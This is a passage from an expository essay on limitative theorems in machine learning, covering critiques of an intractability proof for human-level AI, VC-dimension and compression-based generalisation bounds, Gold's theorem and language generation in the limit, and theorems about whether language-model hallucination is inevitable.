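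This objection succeeds. The theorem shows that, given the usual complexity assumptions, for every fast learning method there is some distribution on which it fails. The conclusion requires every fast method to fail on one particular distribution, that of human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares this with calling a specific satisfiability instance hard because the general problem is NP-complete. The supposed lower bound fails for the same reason. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in several ways, but allowing arbitrary distributions may have made it much harder.

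Guerzhoy doubts that a small repair would be enough. A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, and nobody has one. Saying only that the behaviour can be sampled efficiently is a very weak description, because it also fits some distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would produce. The proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others. Convolutional networks, for example, have a structure suited to images, so they learn from photographs much more easily than a method without that bias would. There may be no comparable bias for human behaviour as a whole, but that would also have to be proved.

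The size limit is another weakness. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of size up to k beats chance, but a larger one might. A learner allowed to return larger programs could therefore succeed in both cases, so its success would not tell them apart. Blum and Rivest's proof has a similar restriction, since it fixes the network at three units. Removing the limit would probably require a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Complexity theorists have shown that if NP problems were easy on average, even if their worst cases were hard, a fast method could learn every function that small circuits compute, from any distribution that can be sampled efficiently. Learning without a size limit can therefore be hard only if NP problems are hard on average, which a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself establish.

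### Possible replies

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct answer to Guerzhoy. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem without discussing the objection, and wrote that the sun would die out before anyone created human-level AI through machine learning. Their preprint stated that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. The printed article changed this to "cannot realistically" and limited the claim to domain-general approximation. Even so, the two papers contain material for a serious reply.

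Its central point would be that ImageNet is a narrow task, while people can deal with an unbounded range of situations and use what they know about one subject in another. In a footnote to the preprint, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", but maintain that the theorem concerns domain-general performance. Van Rooij and colleagues add that engineers cannot avoid the difficulty by having AI systems learn one capacity at a time. If engineers could efficiently build all the parts and combine them, they would have an efficient way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

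The distinction between narrow tasks and general cognition is reasonable, but the proof does not use it. Perfect-vs-Chance is about answering one yes-or-no question on strings of a fixed length, which is as narrow as a task can be. If the proof established that human behaviour is unlearnable, it would establish the same for narrow tasks, including those described in the footnote as learnable. The argument about combining parts assumes that the theorem applies to human cognition, so it cannot support that claim.

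A better reply is that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable, an assumption van Rooij and colleagues describe as reasonable. Human behaviour would then include the outputs of arbitrary algorithms, some of them unlearnable. Guerzhoy anticipates this reply, noting that people have limited working memory and so write down intermediate steps, and that data including those steps may be much easier to learn from. Leaving the steps out can make learning impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but this would not count as a failure to reproduce human intelligence. People also mostly carry out known algorithms, for which code probably already exists.

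This is the most promising way to prove a theorem about people, but it would not establish the announced conclusion. AI-by-Learning requires performance slightly above chance over the whole distribution. A program could fail completely on encrypted messages and still pass easily by doing well on everything else that people do.

Van Rooij and colleagues also respond to the apparent success of existing systems. They say that current AI fails even the theorem's low standard, that it is "wrong in exponentially many situations", and that rigorous tests expose differences that casual use conceals. But a program that is right 99 per cent of the time is also wrong in exponentially many situations, because one per cent of 2ⁿ still grows exponentially. Careful tests that find errors a person would not make are good evidence that a system differs from people, but they do not show that it performs at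 chance. Language models plainly do much better than random strings at producing replies a person might give.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls success certain must show that a feasible procedure exists, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved this. But a forecast that engineers will probably succeed does not require such a proof, and the lack of one does not show that they will fail. NP-hardness also does not imply the "astronomical" resource demands that van Rooij and colleagues predict for situations of human-level complexity. It rules out polynomial-time methods if P differs from NP, but does not determine the resources needed for any particular input size n.

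### Evolution and P versus NP

Guerzhoy's 2026 taxonomy of sceptical arguments distinguishes five claims about human-level language: that it is uncomputable, that it is computable but intractable, that it is tractable to produce but unlearnable from feasible amounts of data, that language models cannot represent it, and that it is not a computational process at all. Guerzhoy treats the argument of van Rooij and colleagues as a model example of the claim about learning, and credits them with stating the argument precisely enough for others to find the flaw.

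Sceptics have also made testable claims about learning. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that the language model GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and they thought no model trained purely on text could. Its successor, GPT-3, could do such sums the same year. Guerzhoy suggests that they may have reasoned from what simpler models can represent, although their prediction was about what models can learn through training.

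The taxonomy also includes an argument about the assumption that P ≠ NP, on which claims of intractability usually depend. Evolution, a physical process, produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P ≠ NP, Guerzhoy argues, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one that we observe only because we would not exist otherwise. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to accept than such an unlikely event. On this view, a sceptic who accepts that minds are physical and simply assumes P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

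The argument is a useful challenge to anyone who thinks no feasible physical process could produce human-level language, but it is a weak reason to doubt that P differs from NP. Evolution had to succeed only once, on one planet, and an NP-hard problem can have any number of easy instances. A simpler explanation is that the instance evolution solved was easier than the worst case.

Evolution also did not solve the problem that van Rooij and colleagues set. It had billions of years, vast numbers of organisms and constant feedback from survival, while Dr. Ingenia has only samples of behaviour. Children are closer to Dr. Ingenia's position because they learn language in a few years from a modest number of examples, but evolution has already shaped their brains. Their success suggests that a good inductive bias can make human language learnable. NP-hardness does not settle whether engineers can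 find a bias that works as well for everything people do, which is an empirical question.

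## Bounds on how many examples a network needs

A network that fits all its training examples may still fail on new ones. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between its error rates on the training examples and on new examples from the same source. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved general conditions under which this gap is small, and their work became the core of statistical learning theory. It also lent support to the popular rule that a network needs more training examples than weights. The rule comes from treating an upper bound as a necessary condition, and networks routinely work well with fewer training examples than weights.

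### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension

The classifiers that one network can compute with different weights form a class. This class *shatters* a set of points if it contains a classifier that produces each possible labelling of the points as positive or negative. The *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

For straight lines in the plane, the dimension is three. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight labellings, and a line can produce each one, either by cutting off one corner or by leaving all three on the same side. Three points in a row cannot be shattered, but the definition requires only that some set of three can be. No set of four points can be shattered. If the points are the corners of a square, labelling one pair of opposite corners 1 and the other pair 0 produces the exclusive-or pattern, which no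 single threshold unit can compute. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, proved that a network of threshold units with W weights and N units has a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eN). In general, though, the number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to the VC dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α and an infinite VC dimension.

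### A number that is enough for any distribution

If someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data, its error rate on m random examples approximates its true error rate, as a poll approximates an election result. The chance that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²m). But training uses the examples to choose the classifier, so a guarantee has to cover every classifier it might choose. With M possible classifiers, the chance that the two rates differ by more than ε for at least one of them is at most M times that bound. With at least (ln M + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²) examples, this chance is at most δ.

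A network has infinitely many possible weights, but on m examples they produce only finitely many labellings. If the VC dimension is d, there are at most (em/d)^d of them once m exceeds d, which is far fewer than 2^m when m is large. A refined version of the argument gives the *uniform-convergence bound*. Up to a constant factor,

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every classifier in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. This holds for any distribution of examples.

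A lower bound matches this. For every learning method, there is a distribution on which it needs about that many examples to come within ε of the best classifier in the class. Such a distribution can be built on d points that the class shatters, with each point's label random but leaning slightly, by about ε, towards positive or negative. Detecting a lean that small takes about 1/ε² labels, and the learner has to do this separately at each point because the labels at one point carry no information about the others.

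Photographs are different because one picture of a cat carries information about others. The two bounds together settle how many examples a method needs if it must succeed on every distribution, but neither shows how many it needs for a particular collection of photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a finite dimension is necessary to guarantee success, but that a method can succeed without a guarantee.

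The bound can far exceed the number of examples a network needs in practice. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on it. If we take the VC dimension to be 1.6 million, set ε at 10 per cent and ignore constants, the bound gives 160 million images, 3,200 times the number available. The network still classified 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly, and 89.31 per cent when training included randomly cropped copies. Because it also fitted every training image, its generalisation gap with the cropped copies was under 11 points, close to the 10-point target.

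### The examples-per-weight rule

Baum and Haussler studied networks with N threshold units and W weights that already fit nearly all their training examples. In this case, the required number of examples grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². They proved that if such a network misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of at least (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) random examples, it will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction ε of new ones. They also showed that for networks with one hidden layer, any method that uses fewer than about W/ε examples will fail on some distributions.

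From these results, Baum and Haussler suggested that the appropriate number of examples is about W/ε, where W is the number of weights and ε is the target error, ignoring constants and logarithms. A target of 10 per cent error then calls for ten times as many examples as weights. Bernard Widrow had already proposed this as a rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler reported that it seemed to work fairly well in practice.

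For the CIFAR-10 network, the rule gives 16 million images. The proved formula, if we apply it to that network even though the network has different units, gives more than three billion. So the rule didn't follow from the sufficient condition, and its constant came from experience. It didn't follow from the lower bound either. Baum and Haussler put that bound under the heading "Conditions necessary for valid generalization", although they explained that it concerned the worst-case distribution. Anyone who remembered the heading but forgot the explanation would conclude that a network with more weights than examples could not work.

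*For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than …* (Bartlett, 1996) corrected this conclusion from within the theory. It starts from the observation that networks often succeed with considerably fewer examples than weights. The VC dimension depends only on which side of the threshold an output falls, but training usually pushes outputs well away from the threshold, and Bartlett used this extra information. Under the *fat-shattering dimension*, a set of points counts as shattered only if the network can produce every labelling by a clear margin. A network with small weights cannot change its output sharply between similar inputs, so it can shatter relatively few points in this sense, however many units it has.

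Suppose that the weights into each unit have magnitudes adding up to at most A, and that the network has l layers and n inputs. Bartlett proved that its true error exceeds the share of training examples that it fails to classify correctly by a clear margin by at most about

(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) · √(log n / m),

where c is a constant. The number of weights does not appear. This does not contradict the earlier lower bounds, which hold for every learning method but only on some distributions. On such a distribution, a network with small weights may be unable to classify the training examples by a clear margin, and Bartlett's theorem then promises little.

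Bartlett's theorem shows that a network does not always need more examples than weights. It is much less useful for calculating how many examples are enough, because with five layers and cA equal to 10, the factor in front of the square root is 10¹⁵.

### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues then tested the theory by replacing every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and training the same network with the same settings. This left no connection between images and labels to learn, but the network still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images. It classified 9.78 per cent of the test images correctly, about as many as guessing would. Training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned random labels with 95.20 per cent accuracy. Networks could also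 fit images made of random pixels.

This result shows that better constants cannot make the classical bound useful for this network. A uniform-convergence bound that depends only on the network and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, where the gap was about 90 points. For 50,000 images, any such bound must therefore be at least about 90 points, even for the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points. An explanation of the smaller gap has to take account of the data, the training method or both.

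Many researchers had credited *regularisation*, which discourages complicated solutions during training, for example by penalising large weights. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped a little but was not essential. Without cropping or a penalty on large weights, the CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. Some networks also fitted the random labels perfectly with the penalty on, which counts against the simplest version of Bartlett's explanation.

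The examples-per-weight rule is also a bad guide to model size. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that, as a model grows, its error on new examples often falls and then rises, as in the classical picture, until the model is just large enough to fit all its training data. If the model keeps growing, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern called *double descent*. A developer who followed the rule would stop enlarging the model before the second fall.

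### The limits of uniform convergence

After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to repair the bounds by counting only the classifiers that training reaches on the given data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this repair can fail even in its most extreme form.

Their simplest example is a classifier that computes a single weighted sum. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label, and a great many coordinates of random noise. After one step of gradient descent, the weights equal the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct label. The noise adds almost nothing, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier is almost always right.

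The weights include each training input's own noise, which adds about 32 to that input's score. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input but keep the signals and labels the same, the score for the correct label becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The reversed data set was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

Uniform convergence lets a theorist discard a small share of unusual data sets. For the bound to be small, every remaining classifier's error on every remaining data set must be close to its true error. But any share small enough to discard leaves some data set together with its reversal. The classifier trained on that data set has a true error near zero and an error of 100 per cent on the reversal, so the bound cannot be much below 100 per cent, even though the theorist has counted only classifiers with low true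 error.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to identify which of two nearby spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lay on. Its test error fell steadily as they added training examples. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of them wrong. They also calculated several published bounds for networks that read handwritten digits. When they trained these networks on one example at a time, the bounds increased with the size of the training set, while the actual error shrank.

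Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is also limitative, and people can overextend it as easily as the earlier ones. It covers settings they constructed, and they conjecture that it extends to deep networks in general. They add that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation. The theorem also does not conflict with the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the classical result does not settle whether uniform convergence can explain the success of one algorithm on one distribution.

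### Bounds based on compressed size

Another kind of bound avoids treating all classifiers alike. The simple proof for M classifiers gives each of them an equal share, δ/M, of the permitted chance of failure. We can instead give each classifier h a share P(h)δ, as long as we fix the numbers P(h) before seeing the data and they add up to no more than one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

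true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

A natural choice is to make P(h) smaller for classifiers that take more bits to store, so that ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.7 times the number of bits. With 50,000 images, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits then has a true error at most about eight points above its training error. If the network is instead stored as 1.6 million weights at 32 bits each, the bound allows a gap of about 1,900 points, which makes it *vacuous*, meaning no better than what guessing would achieve.

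Related *PAC-Bayes* bounds apply the same idea to a probability distribution over similar networks instead of a single network. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites a 2022 bound of this kind for a network with millions of weights. Under that bound, the network's error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent probability.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained a highly compressible version of GPT-2 and proved that its top guess for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is wrong at most 96.41 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing. The guarantee is weak, and the model was poor and often wrote ungrammatical text.

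The bound also ranks the models in the wrong order. Prediction error is measured here in bits, where lower is better and guessing scores 15.62. The compressed model had a bound of 12.12 and scored 10.53 on held-out text. The ordinary version scored much better, at 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, improved on this by counting tokens instead of documents as examples, which gave them far more data and made extreme compression unnecessary. For versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models stored at two bits per weight, they bounded the next-token error at 47.50 per cent with 7 billion weights and 58.26 per cent with 70 billion. These models write well, but the guarantee covers only what would happen if the next token were drawn again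 after passages already in the data, not after new passages. Lotfi and Kuang's group reply that many different tokens can follow the same passage, so memorising the data would not be enough to achieve such a bound. They also estimated the quantity they bound for several GPT-2 models and found that it closely tracked the models' performance on other tasks. This correlation is useful evidence, but it is not part of the guarantee.

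More recent bounds are still loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by how many internal features a model uses rather than how many weights it has. For Google's Gemma-2B, it gives a bound of 13.60 bits, while the measured error is 6.43 and guessing would give 17.97. Researchers have made more progress on the effect of scale. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound for models whose training data grows in proportion to their number of weights. The bound improves as the models grow, partly because larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are stored less precisely.

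### Whether the older theory was enough

Wilson argues that none of this required a new theory of generalisation. Bounds based on P(h) have existed for decades, and they do not grow merely because a network can fit random labels. They depend on the solution that training finds. The bound can be small for a network trained on real images, because its solution can be highly compressible, but it is large for a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels, because the network has to store them.

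Other kinds of model can also behave this way. Wilson reproduces the behaviour with a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty that is heavier on higher powers. The polynomial follows a simple trend when the data have one, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson calls this preference for simple solutions a *soft inductive bias*, because it does not exclude complicated ones.

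Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this leaves a gap in the explanation. The classical theorems link a small class of classifiers to a small generalisation gap without assuming that the world is simple. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of individual classifiers, which depends on the language used to describe them. A classifier with a short description in one code may have a long one in another. Compression bounds hold for any code fixed in advance, but they are tight only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions in that code. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this is a substantive assumption about the data, and that calling it "Occam's razor" does not justify it.

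The two sides are partly answering different questions. Once someone has trained a network, compressed it and measured its training error, the bound applies to the compressed network without assuming that the world is simple. In that sense Wilson is right that old theory covers the new cases. But the bound does not explain why training on photographs or text produces compressible networks. Wilson cites evidence that both neural networks and real-world data favour short descriptions, which is an empirical claim of the kind that Sterkenburg and colleagues say needs support.

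Part of the explanation probably lies in the networks themselves rather than in how people train them. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random, without gradient descent, until a network happened to fit its training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new examples as trained ones. This suggests that, among the weights that fit real data, those that generalise well greatly outnumber those that do not. Larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions even more strongly, and Wilson calls the reason an open question.

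## Gold's theorem and proofs that hallucination is inevitable

The sample-size bounds of learning theory concern how many random examples a learner needs to get within some margin of error. An older theory requires the learner to get the answer exactly right but allows unlimited examples. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, under this theory, no learner can always identify the right language from correct sentences alone, even for some quite simple collections of languages. Gold's theorem and its successors describe what happens as time or input grows without limit. People have often treated them as forecasts about actual children and chatbots, overlooking the gap between an asymptotic result and a practical one.

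### Identifying a language in the limit

Gold defines a language as a set of sentences, which are finite strings of symbols. A teacher picks a language from a collection that the learner knows in advance, and presents sentences from that language one at a time, forever. The teacher may use any order and repeat sentences, but must present every sentence in the language at least once and no others. After each sentence, the learner names a language. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, it always names the right one. That point can come arbitrarily late, and the learner need not know that it has reached it. To succeed on a collection, the learner must identify every language in the collection, whatever order the teacher chooses.

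The collection of all finite languages is easy to learn. The learner guesses that the language is the set of sentences it has seen so far. Once the teacher has presented every sentence in the language, this guess is right and never changes.

Adding a single infinite language makes the collection unlearnable. Suppose that language consists of the sentences s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The teacher can defeat any learner as follows:

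1. Repeat s₁ until the learner names the language {s₁}. If it never does, it has failed on that language.
2. Then present s₁ and s₂ until the learner names {s₁, s₂}.
3. Add s₃, and continue in the same way.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it fails on a finite language. Otherwise it changes its guess infinitely often on a stream that contains exactly the sentences of the infinite language, so it fails on that language.

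The theorem covers most of the standard classes of formal grammar, because even the simplest of them can produce every finite language and some infinite ones. But Gold proved that a learner can identify every language in a far larger collection if the teacher also presents incorrect sentences and labels them as incorrect.

### The argument for innate grammar

Many psychologists believe that children learn their language without being told which sentences are wrong. Combined with Gold's theorem, this seemed to settle an old dispute about how much of the mind is innate. Johnson (2004) reconstructs the argument in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. If children could consider any language, they would face a collection that Gold proved unlearnable. Yet they do learn, without corrections, so something must restrict the languages they consider. Children need this restriction early, and it seems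 too complicated for them to have learned it, so it must be innate.

Johnson shows that many critics of this argument misunderstood the theorem. Some thought it meant that complex sentence structure makes a language unlearnable, but the theorem is about collections of languages. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always names it. Others objected that Gold had assumed an unbiased learner with unlimited memory, but the proof applies to every learner, including biased and forgetful ones.

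Johnson's own objection is that "learnable" has two meanings. Children acquire something close to the language around them within a few years, from ordinary speech (about 4.3 million sentences, by one estimate Johnson cites). Gold's criterion requires the learner to identify the language exactly from every possible stream of sentences, but allows unlimited time. A deadline would make even some collections of two languages unlearnable, because the teacher could present only sentences that both languages share until the deadline passed.

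Gold's theorem does not show that children need any restriction if "learnable" describes what children actually do. If the word means identification in the limit, nobody has shown that children can do this on every stream. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, a result that causes no trouble for actual calculators.

This objection defeats the argument from Gold's theorem, though children may still have innate knowledge of language for which there is other evidence.

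### Learning from random sentences

The teacher in Gold's proof withholds new sentences until the learner settles on a guess, which ordinary speakers do not do. Suppose an infinite language consists of "good", "very good", "very very good" and so on, and that speakers use k "very"s with probability 1/2^(k+1). The chance that a thousand sentences all have at most three "very"s is then about 10⁻²⁸. A learner that knows these probabilities and hears a thousand such sentences can safely conclude that it is hearing a different language.

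This idea works for any numbered list of languages if the probabilities of each language's sentences are known. The learner names the first language on the list whose probabilities match the observed frequencies to within a margin that shrinks slowly as sentences accumulate. With probability one, there comes a point after which the right language always passes this test and every language before it on the list always fails. James Horning proved a result of this kind for probabilistic grammars in 1969. Dana Angluin later showed that the learner needs some knowledge of the probabilities. If they can be arbitrary, random presentation gives the learner no advantage over Gold's setting.

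The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that children learn by noticing that sentences they expected never occur. Johnson correctly replies that Gold's theorem also covers learners who do this. But the suggestion is much more plausible for real children, because the people who talk to them are not trying to mislead them. However, the probabilistic results do not limit how long learning can take either, so they do not show that four million sentences are enough.

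### Generating sentences without identifying the language

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's adversarial teacher but changed the learner's task from naming the language to producing a correct sentence that the teacher has not yet presented. They proved that a single algorithm eventually does this without further mistakes for every countable collection of infinite languages (one whose languages can be put in a numbered list). The languages must be infinite because the learner would otherwise run out of new sentences.

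In their simplest example, the "sentences" are whole numbers and each language is a sequence of equally spaced numbers that continues for ever, either upwards only or in both directions. No learner can identify every language in this collection, but generating from them is easy. A learner that has seen 7 and 10 can safely produce 13, 16 and 19, because every sequence that contains 7 and 10 also contains those. It doesn't need to know whether the true step is 3 or 1, or whether the sequence also runs downwards for ever.

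Other collections offer no such safe continuation. An obvious strategy is to generate from the first language on the list that contains everything seen so far. This fails if that language contains the true one and more besides, because no correct sentence will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore call a language *critical* if it contains everything seen so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that does so too. Their proof has three steps:

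1. Only finitely many languages come before the true one on the list. Any of these that does not contain the whole true language lacks one of its sentences, and drops out once the teacher presents that sentence. From then on, the true language is critical.
2. Of any two critical languages, the one later on the list lies inside the earlier one.
3. After t sentences, the learner takes the last critical language among the first t on the list and produces a new sentence from it. Once t is large enough, that language is the true one or part of it, so the sentence is correct.

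The learner never knows when it has reached this point. For finite collections of languages, but not infinite ones, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a number of examples that is enough to guarantee success. Even this guarantee can fail when the learner has to complete a user's prompt. Suppose two languages agree on all sentences that begin with "a" but share none that begin with "b". A learner that has seen only "a" sentences, however many, cannot reliably complete a prompt that begins with "b".

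*Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) cites a proof by Charikar and Pabbaraju about infinite collections of languages. If an algorithm can only check whether particular sentences belong to particular candidate languages, it cannot guarantee in general that the number of examples it needs will depend on the language but not on the order in which the teacher presents them.

The algorithm may also generate from ever smaller parts of the language, so its output can become less varied. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for many collections of languages, a learner that goes beyond its examples must either produce some incorrect sentences or leave out part of the language.

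Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem has the opposite conclusion to Gold's because it uses a different criterion of success. It removes one reason to think that producing language from examples is impossible, but it does not predict how well a model will write after training on a given amount of text.

### A ground truth that every model gets wrong

A language model's fluent, confident falsehoods are usually called *hallucinations*. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that nobody can eliminate them. They treat a model as a program with one output for each input, and define the "ground truth" as a function f that gives the only correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

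Their proof is a diagonal argument, like Turing's. They list all the models under consideration, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define f(sᵢ) as a string that differs from the outputs of h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ. Each hₖ is therefore wrong on sₖ and on every later input, whatever the model's architecture or training data.

The proof fixes the models first and then constructs a ground-truth function f that contradicts them. To conclude that real models must hallucinate, Xu and colleagues add the premise that the "formal world is a part of the real world". But the conclusion requires a more specific premise, that the questions people ask have answers like those f gives. The same construction can produce an f that makes a pocket calculator wrong about infinitely many sums, but only because f assigns those sums answers that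 are not their real totals.

Xu and colleagues almost concede this when they write that a model that answers unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world". They also accept that their theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside sources, which provide information about f beyond the training examples.

The proofs identify some specific tasks that are too hard for current models, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 30, there are over a billion such strings. This is a real limit, but it does not explain why a model invents someone's birthday.

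### Infinitely many errors with negligible probability

An infinite set of inputs can be extremely rare. If a prompt has length n with probability 1/2ⁿ, only about one prompt in a billion is longer than 30 characters, even though there are infinitely many such prompts. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this fact to answer Xu and colleagues in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that, for any ground truth and any distribution of prompts, a suitable training method makes the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough correct examples from the same distribution.

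The two theorems are compatible. In Xu and colleagues' construction, the guaranteed errors start further down the list of inputs as training proceeds, so the common inputs can all come before them.

The training method in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorises its examples and returns an empty string for anything else. If the alphabet has 27 characters and 99.5 per cent of prompts are at most 20 characters long, their formula requires more than 10³⁴ examples to bring the hallucination rate below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. They acknowledge that the number can be huge, and show that it cannot be much smaller without assumptions about language. Their theorem is therefore no better than Xu and colleagues' as a forecast about real models, but it succeeds as a rebuttal because it shows that hallucinating on infinitely many inputs does not imply hallucinating often.

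Suzuki and colleagues also argue that such rare errors are negligible in practice, as information theorists usually assume, but allow that this may depend on the application. It depends especially on who chooses the inputs, because an attacker looking for a prompt that makes a model fail does not pick prompts at random.

### Calibration and abstention

Other theorems do predict how often a model will hallucinate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower bound on the hallucination rate of *calibrated* models, whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can reply "I don't know".

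Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has seen. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern an unseen fact. If that share is s, each question has E possible wrong answers and there are N training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99 per cent probability, no lower than

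s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays appear once and δ is zero. The bound is then about 8 per cent with a million examples and 19 per cent with a billion. With ten thousand it is below zero, and therefore vacuous. Because the formula includes these corrections, anyone can check whether the result applies at a given size, which is impossible with a theorem that holds only "in the limit".

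The bound mainly concerns *base models*, which have completed only the first stage of training, predicting text. This stage tends to make δ small, but later training can make it large again. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound does not rule out such a program, because it is badly calibrated. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

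This refutes the claim that every model must hallucinate, but a database with a calculator is far from a general-purpose assistant. It is harder to build a model that answers a wide range of questions and says "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because "I don't know" scores nothing while a guess might be right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 75 per cent, the penalty is three points.

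In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. Although the instructions explained the scoring, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering. Their scores improved when each model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, so at least some of their hallucinations were avoidable.

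### A conditional impossibility theorem

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves a more limited result than the title suggests. It concerns how a model combines the contributions of its internal components. Suppose that all the components hold the same relevant fact and compete to assert it. Then no way of combining them can do all of the following:

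- report their knowledge truthfully;
- add no confidence beyond what they supplied;
- keep every relevant component contributing;
- give the best answer that their knowledge allows.

Without such competition, the conflict can disappear. Karpowicz says that the theorem establishes excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer, and does not prove that every model or every query must fail.

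Whether the extra confidence is a fault depends on the evidence behind it. Suppose two components each give the same one of two answers a probability of 80 per cent. A language model typically adds their scores before converting them to probabilities, which gives that answer 94 per cent. This is correct if the components relied on independent evidence and neither answer was more likely beforehand, but if they relied on the same evidence, the probability should be only 80 per cent. The theorem also depends on a stated rule for how much confidence to credit to each component, so anyone who concludes from it that a real model is overconfident needs a reason to accept that rule.

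### Smaller exponents for 3SUM and shortest paths

People can also read too much into asymptotic results that sound encouraging. Claude's algorithm for the three-number problem 3SUM, published in October 2026, lowered the exponent only from 2 to 1.9992. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* shows that the same method lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network.

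Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM improvement is a factor of (10⁹)^0.0008, or about 1.017, for a list of a billion numbers. The shortest-paths improvement is about 1.007 for a network of a million points, and would reach a factor of two only beyond 10⁶⁰² points. Constant factors could easily outweigh such small gains.

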